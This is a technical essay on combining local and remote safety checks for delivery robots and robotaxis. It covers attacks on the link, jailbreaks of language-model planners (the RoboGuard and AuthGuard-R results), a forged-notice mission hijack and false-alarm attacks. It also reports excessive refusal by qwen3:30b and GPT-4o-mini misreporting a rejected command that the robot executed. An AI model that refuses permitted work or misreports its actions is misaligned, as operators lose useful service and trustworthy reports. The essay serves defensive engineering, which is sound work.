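Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, use the same methods to protect a robot's whole mission. They point out that the robot has to remember which authorisations it has used, so if a crash restores an older copy of its memory, a used authorisation can become valid again. To prevent this, they suggest storage that survives a crash, a counter that can only go up, or a trusted remote record. For single verdicts, the robot can instead discard all open requests when it restarts.

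Several robotaxi companies describe similar protection in their letters to Senator Markey. May Mobility requires the vehicle and anything that connects to it to identify themselves with digital certificates, and it blocks unauthorised commands. Waymo encrypts its connections and authenticates both ends. Tesla sends video, sensor data and commands over authenticated, encrypted channels. None of the three says whether it ties each answer to one request or one movement.

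### A blocked connection

Signing messages doesn't prevent an attacker from blocking them. The attacker can also choose when to block the connection, so the figures for random loss no longer apply. If the delivery robot follows its local check when the remote verdict is missing, an attacker who blocks every verdict causes it to miss 100 hazards. If the robot stops instead, the attacker can keep it stopped wherever it is.

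The robot can reduce both harms by restricting its movements while it is cut off. For example, it could finish crossing a road under the local check but refuse to enter a building site, where recognizing many hazards requires understanding what things are. An attacker could still delay the delivery, but would find it harder to strand the robot in traffic or lead it into wet cement.

An attacker who blocks only the "stop" verdicts would be harder to notice than one who blocks every message. Encryption hides a message's contents, but its length or timing may still reveal the verdict. The service can prevent this by sending messages of equal length at regular intervals, which also lets the robot quickly detect a missing message.

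Zoox's vehicles communicate over a private wireless network that only authorised Zoox devices can access. This makes intrusion harder, but the network can still lose its signal. Waymo moves work to another centre if one has an outage, which helps if someone attacks a centre but not if there is interference near a car. An attack on a regional network could strand a whole fleet, so an operator needs the same kind of emergency plan for an attack as for a blackout.

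### A compromised remote service

If an attacker takes over the remote service itself, the service's false verdicts carry valid signatures. The attacker can also do much wider damage than by attacking one robot, because a single service may judge proposals for the whole fleet. The company can make such a takeover harder and limit the damage from one.

The robotaxi companies put much of their effort into controlling who can log in. Waymo and Tesla require a hardware device in addition to other credentials. Waymo's assistants work on company devices, and each account can use only the features for which the assistant has passed certification. A separate system that the assistants can't access enforces this. Tesla's software assigns each connection to a car, so its assistants can't connect whenever they like. Motional gives its staff only the access they need and separates their duties. Its staff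 can see the street through the car's outside cameras but can't see or hear the passengers.

May Mobility logs login attempts, reviews access regularly and monitors the traffic between vehicles and servers for threats. Nuro names authentication, encryption and access controls, but argues that publishing details could create vulnerabilities. Interiano likewise offered Markey's office a private briefing on Aurora's security. Such caution is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how well the systems are protected. Waymo says an independent audit of its remote assistance programme covered cybersecurity. None of the companies' letters gives results from a simulated attack.

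Limiting what a remote message can authorise protects the robot even after a break-in. Aurora's trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so an attacker with a stolen account can't drive them. May Mobility's assistants also have no access to the vehicle's controls. Tesla's assistants can drive a car as a last resort, and they can also unlock its doors, reboot its systems and change its destination. A stolen Tesla account could therefore be more dangerous, even with the speed limit on remote driving.

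Waymo presents its cars' ability to refuse unsafe guidance as part of its protection against cyberattack. That ability should help if an attacker suggests a dangerous path. But in Austin, a remote assistant's wrong answer about a school bus sent a car past the bus without anyone suggesting a path, and an attacker's answer could do the same. The earlier calculation, which treats the assistant as 98% accurate, doesn't apply here because an attacker can choose when to answer wrongly. The limits on remote guidance therefore have to cover factual answers as well as movements, as in the earlier rule that a "No" releases the car only if its own sensors agree.

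For riskier actions, the robot can require more than one approval. Chepuri and Srivastava propose one approval for ordinary movements, two for actions such as entering a restricted area, and a set number from a larger group of approvers for the most dangerous ones. An attacker who steals one account can then authorise only ordinary movements. This works only if the approvers keep separate keys, since a service that holds all the keys can supply every approval.

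### Deceived sensors and false alarms

An attacker can change what the local check detects by changing the scene in front of the robot's camera. The robot can verify who sent a message, but the light entering its camera carries no signature to check. Signing the camera image wouldn't help, because the camera would have accurately recorded a deceptive scene.

If the remote service judges the same image as the onboard check, one deception may defeat both. The table no longer applies in that case, because it assumes that one check still works. If both return "clear" for every hazard, all 500 hazards get through under any rule that uses their verdicts. Giving the two checks different kinds of sensors or viewpoints helps here too, because the attacker then has to deceive both.

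Other attacks aim to make the robot stop. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) examines false safety alerts of only a few words that reach a robot through its microphone. The language model halts the robot, as it should for a real warning. Training a model to refuse harmful instructions doesn't solve the problem, because an alert isn't a harmful instruction.

Filtering out warnings would stop the attack, but the robot would then ignore people in danger. The defences in the study only changed the form of the disruption. Robots that no longer halted completely could still get stuck acknowledging alerts, raising false alarms or waiting. A test that counted only full stops would therefore overstate how well a defence worked. *RoboJailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on robots and defences against them, scores usefulness as well as security, which matters because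 a robot that never moved would look perfectly secure on the security score alone.

People near a robot need to be able to stop it without a password, so some false alarms are unavoidable. The designer can make each one less disruptive by having the robot slow down, move out of the way and check the scene again. Remote "stop" messages should still carry a signature, because someone who can forge them might halt the whole fleet, while someone shouting beside a robot can delay only that robot.

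### RoboGuard: turning safety rules into constraints

Ravichandran and colleagues designed RoboGuard to protect a robot even if an attacker has taken control of its language-model planner. It works in two stages. A separate language model, also GPT-4o, receives general safety rules, a description of the robot's possible actions and a map that names the objects and places around it. It never sees the user's instructions, so a malicious instruction can't persuade it directly. It reasons through each rule and writes constraints for the current surroundings in temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen and when. For example, "avoid hazardous areas" might become

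G ¬goto(construction area)

where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". Ordinary software then compares the proposed plan with all the constraints. If the plan satisfies them, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the software produces a plan that does, with the aim of keeping as close to the original as the constraints permit.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven harmful behaviours, each phrased in ten ways, in three simulated environments. This gave 210 trials for each attack.

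| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed deceptive wording | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated rewording | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated rewording with full knowledge of RoboGuard | not tested | 5.2% |

The planner completed all the safe tasks with and without RoboGuard. On a real wheeled robot, an attack that automatically reworded harmful requests succeeded on all 35 without RoboGuard and on none with it. In the simulated office building, removing the guard's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack's success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

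An attacker can try again, so even the 5.2% figure isn't a low accident rate. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of success, 13 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. In practice, an attacker who found a weakness could exploit it on every later attempt.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always enforces the constraints it receives. The remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable constraints, for example when the language model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon. The guard also needs an accurate map, so an attacker could defeat it by spoofing the sensors. Temporal logic may also be a poor fit for hazards that depend on the details of the robot's motion.

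The real robot built its map on board, but Ravichandran and colleagues don't specify where the guard's two stages ran. The reasoning stage presumably needed a connection, since GPT-4o is a cloud model. The researchers didn't compare a local verdict with a remote one, cut the connection or tamper with the guard's messages. A robot could in principle receive constraints from a remote service and enforce them on board, so existing constraints would still apply if the connection were lost. But the robot would not receive new constraints, and in one of the paper's examples, the guard added a constraint about a person only after the robot had discovered that person.

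### AuthGuard-R: checking permission as well as safety

A robot can follow every safety rule and still do something that nobody authorised. In an example from Chepuri and Srivastava, a hospital robot has to take medicine to Station 101, but a printed notice says that the station is closed and that deliveries should go to Station 103. The route to Station 103 is safe, so a safety check would not block it, even though the notice may be false.

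AuthGuard-R prevents this by having the operator sign a structured description of the mission before it begins. The description lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, the numerical limits and the expiry time. The language model can propose any action, but a gate compares each one with the signed mission. The system also records where each piece of information came from. Text that the camera reads can inform the planner, but only an authorised person can change the destination, by signing an updated mission. A separate safety gate judges the physical risk, and the robot acts only if

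authorised = 1 and safe = 1.

Either gate can block an action. If the authorisation gate fails, the robot carries out no ordinary actions, but the operator can approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or returning to a marked safe position.

Chepuri and Srivastava tried to change the missions of two language-model planners, in 120 trials each. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86. The gate rejected all 109. In a smaller test, the safety gate alone accepted all eleven handwritten actions that were unauthorised but physically safe. The two gates together rejected all eleven and accepted all seven legitimate actions.

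The perfect score isn't very surprising, since the gate compares each action with a written list of permissions and should reject anything outside it, however persuasive the attack on the planner. Writing the list correctly is harder. In an early run, the gate let a robot return to its base because the mission left out the intended condition that the battery be low. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

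The paper calls its evaluation preliminary. It used symbolic actions without a robot or simulator, and the seven legitimate actions are too few to show how often the gate would block useful work. The security proofs assume that the gate, its clock and its information about the robot's position are trustworthy. They don't cover jamming, power cuts or physical obstruction.

Chepuri and Srivastava plan to place the gate between the planner and the software that executes its actions, but they haven't tested it there or split the two gates between a robot and a remote service. With the gate on board, a robot that lost its connection could keep enforcing a signed mission. But it wouldn't receive a cancellation from the operator, so it could continue until the mission expired.

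## How can a combined check be built and tested?

No single combining rule suits every disagreement. Averaging dilutes decisive evidence, always deferring to one check lets its mistakes through, and unrestricted vetoes can stop the robot too often. A combiner can limit these problems by applying different rules to different questions, in a fixed order.

### A four-step combiner

For each proposal, the combiner works through these steps:

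1. It applies the local limits that engineers have verified, such as the braking rule, a speed cap and the edge of the permitted area. If the proposal breaks one of them, the robot stops, and no remote answer can change that.
2. It checks the remote verdict's signature, proposal identifier and expiry time, and discards a verdict that fails any of these tests. The one exception is a genuine "stop" that has expired, which stays in force until a newer verdict replaces it.
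3. If it has a calibrated score from each check, it combines them and stops the robot if the odds of danger exceed 1/R, where R is the cost ratio.
4. If it has no usable remote verdict, it follows the fallback that the designer chose for this place and this kind of hazard.

Step 3 multiplies the odds from the two scores and divides the result by the odds of danger before either check, which are 1/19 for the hypothetical delivery robot. If a missed danger counts as 20 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the robot stops when the chance of danger is above about 4.8%. The three proposals below all pass the local limits.

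| Proposal | Local score | Remote score | Combined chance of danger | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll along an open sidewalk | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2% | Go |
| Cross a smooth grey patch | 0.02 | 0.60 | 37% | Stop |
| Enter a gap in a building-site fence | 0.03 | None in time | Not calculated | Stay outside and ask again |

The local check measures the grey patch as flat ground, but the remote service flags it as possible wet cement. Averaging their danger scores equally gives 0.31, so a robot with a stopping threshold of 0.5 would drive in. The combiner stops the robot because the remote score is strong evidence of danger and the local score is only weak evidence of safety.

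At the fence, the robot has no answer from the remote service. On an ordinary sidewalk, a local score of 0.03 would be low enough for it to continue slowly. But many hazards on a building site depend on what things mean, which the local check judges badly, so the designer chose a stricter fallback for building sites. If a child were standing 30 centimetres ahead, step 1 would stop the robot before it used any score.

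This is one defensible design. It assumes that the robot can reach a safe state and that its sensors and brakes meet the specifications used to set the local limits. The calculation in step 3 also assumes that the scores are calibrated and their errors are independent. If the errors are related, engineers can replace the formula with a table of how often cases with each pair of scores turned out to be unsafe. If they lack the data for such a table, they can skip the calculation and let either check stop the robot, although this causes more false stops.

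*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* describes a similar split between robot and server. Its safety shield always runs on the robot and takes 14 milliseconds. A nearby server can rank the candidate actions, but if the ranking takes longer than 300 milliseconds, the robot ignores it and continues with the shield alone. This happened in 0.4% of decisions over a fast local network. If the shield rejects every candidate, the robot tries four fallbacks in order: braking, backing up to an earlier position, searching for a new plan and calling a person.

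A reply can also arrive on time but be unusable. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a vision-language model chooses an evasive manoeuvre for a ship after an alarm. If its answer is malformed, or if repeated queries produce no majority answer, the ship holds its position.

### Why the combiner should be local and simple

The combiner should run on the robot because a lost connection would otherwise disable the local veto as well as the remote service. Remote queries also add delay. *CoreSense* (2026) describes a system that recalls past failures when a robot decides whether to proceed. In a test of 20 queries to the cloud, the median time was 1.3 seconds, during which the delivery robot would travel nearly 3 metres.

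A simple combiner is also easier to verify. Suppose engineers sort the local score into five bands and the remote score into five bands plus "no verdict". With a pass or fail on the local limits, the combiner has 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 possible inputs, and a person can check the decision for each one. Nobody could check every possible input to a language model that read both verdicts and wrote a conclusion. On the benchmark in *CoreSense*, a small fixed set of rules was enough to make the decision safely, while a version that relied on finding similar past cases still went ahead when the evidence conflicted.

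### What verification established in Safe-ROS

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built and partly verified a combiner of this simple kind for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software plans the route. A separate safety program has one rule, to stop if the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. A small program between the planner and the wheels forwards movement commands unchanged unless the safety program requests a stop, in which case it replaces them with zero speed.

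The researchers used a tool that explores every possible run of the safety program to prove that whenever the program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. They also proved, using the verification language Dafny, that the program in the middle always outputs zero speed while a stop request is active. These proofs rule out some serious logical errors, such as a planner command overriding a stop.

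The proofs leave out much of what happens on the street. The property says that the robot "eventually" stops but sets no deadline, so a robot that stopped only after hitting a wall would satisfy it. The safety program also records "stopped" as soon as it sends the stop signal, so the proof would hold even if the wheels kept turning. The Dafny proof covers a model of the middle program, while the robot runs a Python version. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't cover sensor errors, late messages or motor faults, and that a robot can stop in a dangerous place.

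The 5-centimetre limit would also be far too short for the delivery robot. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, it can stop within 5 centimetres only if it is travelling below about 0.3 metres per second.

The design has another weakness that the proofs don't cover. The middle program forwards commands unless it receives a stop request, so if the safety program crashed, commands would still go through as if it had reported "clear". Engineers can fix this by having the safety program regularly signal that it is working, and stopping the robot if the signals cease. The prototype's safety and navigation software also shared a computer and a laser scanner, although Benjumea and colleagues intend to separate the two systems in a final version.

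In laboratory tests, the researchers moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and the robot stopped whenever it detected one within the limit. These tests included the real scanner and wheels, which the proofs did not cover.

### Estimating the weights

To do the calculation in step 3, engineers need to know how often each score occurs with unsafe proposals and how often it occurs with safe ones. Overall accuracy cannot replace these figures. The best configuration that Farooq and colleagues tested labelled 73.4% of frames correctly, but a program that labelled every frame "safe" would have been right for 71.6%. Engineers therefore need many examples that they know are unsafe.

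Failures are rare in normal operation, so engineers have to produce examples of them. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* used a deliberately under-trained planner in simulation, and about 12% of the examples it produced were failures. Without those failures in its training data, the finished system had more collisions and completed fewer tasks.

Scores calibrated on test data enriched with unsafe cases need a correction before use on the street. If 12% of test cases were unsafe but only 5% of real proposals are, a calibrated score of 0.3 from the test corresponds to a risk of about 14% on the street, provided the hazards are otherwise similar.

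Calibration needs its own test, because a check can rank hazards well and still give misleading probabilities. In the same simulation study, removing the training step for calibration barely affected how well the model ranked dangerous actions above safe ones, but raised its calibration error from 0.04 to 0.14. Even the calibrated model, with its threshold set to catch 90% of collisions in one set of examples, caught only 86% in a new set.

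Both checks also have to run on the same scenes. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) points out that learning how several monitors behave together requires joint samples or strong assumptions about independence.

Shadow running is a safe way to collect joint samples. The remote service evaluates live proposals, and the robot logs the verdicts without acting on them. Engineers can then measure the service's delay and compare its verdicts with the local check's before giving the service any authority over the robot.

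Reviewers can also use the log to decide which proposals to examine. If the two checks' errors are independent, the delivery robot's checks disagree on 761 of 10,000 proposals, and 115 of those are unsafe. Reviewing only the disagreements is much quicker than reviewing everything, but it can't reveal the 5 hazards that both checks clear. If 4% of hazards instead get past both checks, the unsafe disagreements fall from 115 to 85 and the joint misses rise from 5 to 20. A drop in disagreements can therefore mean that both checks are missing more hazards, so reviewers also need a random sample of the agreements and some staged hazards.

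### How many unsafe trials are enough?

Suppose engineers stage n independent hazards and the pair of checks misses none. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication, for samples larger than 30. By this rule, engineers need about 300 unsafe trials without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a robot misses no more than 1% of hazards. A single miss raises the number of trials needed to about 475.

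A pair that only just meets the target will usually fail this test, since a true miss rate of 1% gives a 95% chance of at least one miss in 300 trials. Even a pair that misses one hazard in 1,000 has a 26% chance of failing. When misses occur, their number still helps show whether the two checks fail independently. In 300 trials, the delivery robot should miss about 3 hazards if its checks are independent and about 12 if they share misses on 4% of hazards.

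Successive camera frames can't be counted as separate trials because they aren't independent. The recordings used by Farooq and colleagues contain 1,419 unsafe frames but only 86 unsafe events. If a check caught them all, counting frames would give an upper bound of 0.2% on the miss rate, while counting events would give 3.5%. Even 3.5% may be too optimistic, because the events come from only 25 recordings.

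The result also applies only to the mix of hazards tested. For example, 300 trials with wet cement provide no evidence about how well the check handles children behind vans. A designer who wants a 1% bound for each kind of hazard needs about 300 trials of each.

### When nobody learns the outcome

If either check can stop the delivery robot, it halts for 495 unsafe and about 656 safe proposals. Ordinary operation doesn't show which stops were false, because nobody sees what would have happened if the robot had continued.

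The proposals the robot carries out are just as misleading. Only 5 of them are unsafe, and both checks missed all 5. An engineer who used only these proposals would calculate that each check misses 100% of hazards, when the true figures are 20% and 5%.

A robot can recover some of this information by recording for several seconds after each stop. If a child then runs across the planned path, the stop was probably right. Even if nothing happens, the stop may have been a reasonable precaution. For static hazards such as wet cement, someone can check the site in person.

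Staged trials avoid the problem because the engineers know the right answer in advance. They can also use dummies instead of people. Where a hazard can cause only minor damage, engineers can also let the robot carry out a random sample of doubtful proposals at crawling speed, with a person beside it. Having reviewers judge recorded images is cheaper, but they can't see anything the camera missed.

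### Why tests must count both kinds of error

A check can avoid missing hazards by letting the robot do little. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) tested language models that control a humanoid robot working beside a person. The models had to follow five rules, including a speed limit of 30% when the person was within a metre and a complete stop within half a metre. The researchers ran each 100-command session five times per condition.

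In a preliminary simulation, the model qwen3:30b broke no rules but refused 62% of commands. A score based only on violations would rank it equal to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also broke none. Some refusals were correct because the rules sometimes required the robot to stay still, so 62% is not a false-stop rate. But Bajrami and colleagues treat the result as excessive caution, and their benchmark separates this from correct behaviour by grading each safety decision as correct, too restrictive, not restrictive enough or a full violation.

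The test also shows why engineers should judge results by the robot's actions rather than the model's replies. With a person 0.6 metres away, GPT-4o-mini replied that it had rejected a command to move at 50% speed, but the robot moved at that speed. The models tested were all fairly small, so the results are a better guide to designing tests than to what the strongest models in 2026 can do.

The simulated robot arm in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* provides a second example. Each row covers 600 attempts.

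| Configuration | Tasks completed | Collisions | Robot got stuck | Actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 16% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Shield and ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 14% |
| Shield and random choice | 31% | 7% | 22% | 15% |

Random choice behind a shield caused fewer collisions than the learned ranking alone, but completed about half as many tasks. Adding the shield to the ranking cut collisions from 9% to 3%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. Completed tasks rose from 59% to 62%, but that increase could easily be due to chance. Some collisions still occurred with the shield in place, so satisfying its rules didn't guarantee safety even in simulation.

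A useful report on the delivery robot would give the share of unsafe proposals the check missed, the share of safe proposals it wrongly stopped, and the number of times the robot used each fallback.

### Why an update invalidates old weights

A check's error rates apply only to the model version and setting in which they were measured. In the text-based part of their test, Bajrami and colleagues gave the same models a shorter conversation history. GPT-4o-mini's violations rose from 3.8 to 7.2 per session, although it made fewer procedural mistakes, such as refusing a permitted movement. A designer who still weighted the model's verdicts by its earlier error rates would have trusted its "clear" verdicts too much.

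The link between a model's confidence and its correctness can even reverse when its inputs change. In the tests by Farooq and colleagues, the model InternVL was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right, and this gap was largest when it received 26 to 32 camera frames and no other data. When the researchers added motion and laser readings to the same number of frames, the model became slightly more confident when it was right. A confidence weighting based on one configuration would have been harmful in the other.

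Even a change in a model's input is a reason to repeat the calibration. The operator should keep any cloud model at a fixed version, because an unannounced update by the provider could change the error rates. While a new version is being tested in shadow mode, the robot can keep using the old one. If the old version is no longer available, the robot can act on the new version's "stop" verdicts but ignore its "clear" verdicts until the tests are complete.

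### Injecting faults

Normal driving rarely produces the failures that matter most, so engineers have to cause them deliberately. In fault injection, they break one part of the system at a chosen moment and record what the robot does.

| Fault | How to create it | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hold back remote replies for 1, 3 and 10 seconds | Discard each "clear" that has expired |
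| Disconnection | Cut the link before a request, during the wait and just after a "clear" | Use the fallback for that place and hazard |
| Wrong remote answer | Change "stop" to "clear" for staged hazards | Obey every local limit, while testers count the hazards that get through |
| Shared blind spot | Cover the camera, or hide a dummy from every sensor | Slow down if it can detect the lost view, while testers count the joint misses |

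The last two tests measure damage as well as correct behaviour. For example, covering a camera that both checks use shows how many hazards they both miss, and repeating the test with a different sensor shows whether that sensor would reduce the number.

Engineers should also test whether the system recovers once a fault is fixed. In the humanoid benchmark, GPT-4o-mini sometimes kept refusing commands for up to eight turns after a disconnected camera came back. Combinations of faults can cause further problems. When the camera was off and a person was nearby, an early run of Gemini 2.5 Flash requested a stop hundreds of times without finishing its reply. Later runs allowed at most 20 requests per command. A robot needs a timer outside the model to detect when the service is running but never answers.

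Passing a test is informative only if a bad system could fail it. In one trial on a physical humanoid, Bajrami and colleagues disconnected the camera, and the robot correctly stayed still. But its model, qwen3:30b, had refused most commands in simulation, so the robot might have stayed still even with the camera connected. A better test would also give the same command with the camera connected and confirm that the robot moves.

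### Analysing the whole control loop

Fault injection covers only the faults that somebody has thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding others. Engineers list the harms they want to prevent and draw the control loop, from the people in charge to the motors. For each command, they ask what happens if it is missing, wrong, too early or too late, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon.

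*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies the method to a warehouse robot at Amazon Robotics. Several of its scenarios involve no broken part. In one, a passing robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds while a person steps into the hidden area. In another, a warehouse runs 50 robots on a system designed for 20, and the delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. Radio interference can also block an emergency stop command without the robot detecting that one was sent.

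Negri turns these scenarios into testable requirements. For example, the robot must confirm a safety command within 10 milliseconds, and the sender must repeat an unconfirmed command up to three times so that every command arrives within 50 milliseconds. In his slides, Negri lists the design as meeting all eight requirements, but the ten-robot pilot had not yet taken place. No test could prove that every command will arrive, since 3,000 successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of 0.1%. Lasting interference would also block the repeated commands. A robot that stops when it no longer receives a regular signal doesn't need the stop command to arrive.

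The same questions apply to the people and messages around the delivery robot. For example, if the report of a local stop is missing, the assistant may repeat an instruction that the local check has already rejected. The Zurich controller similarly repeated his order to descend without knowing that TCAS had told the crew to climb.
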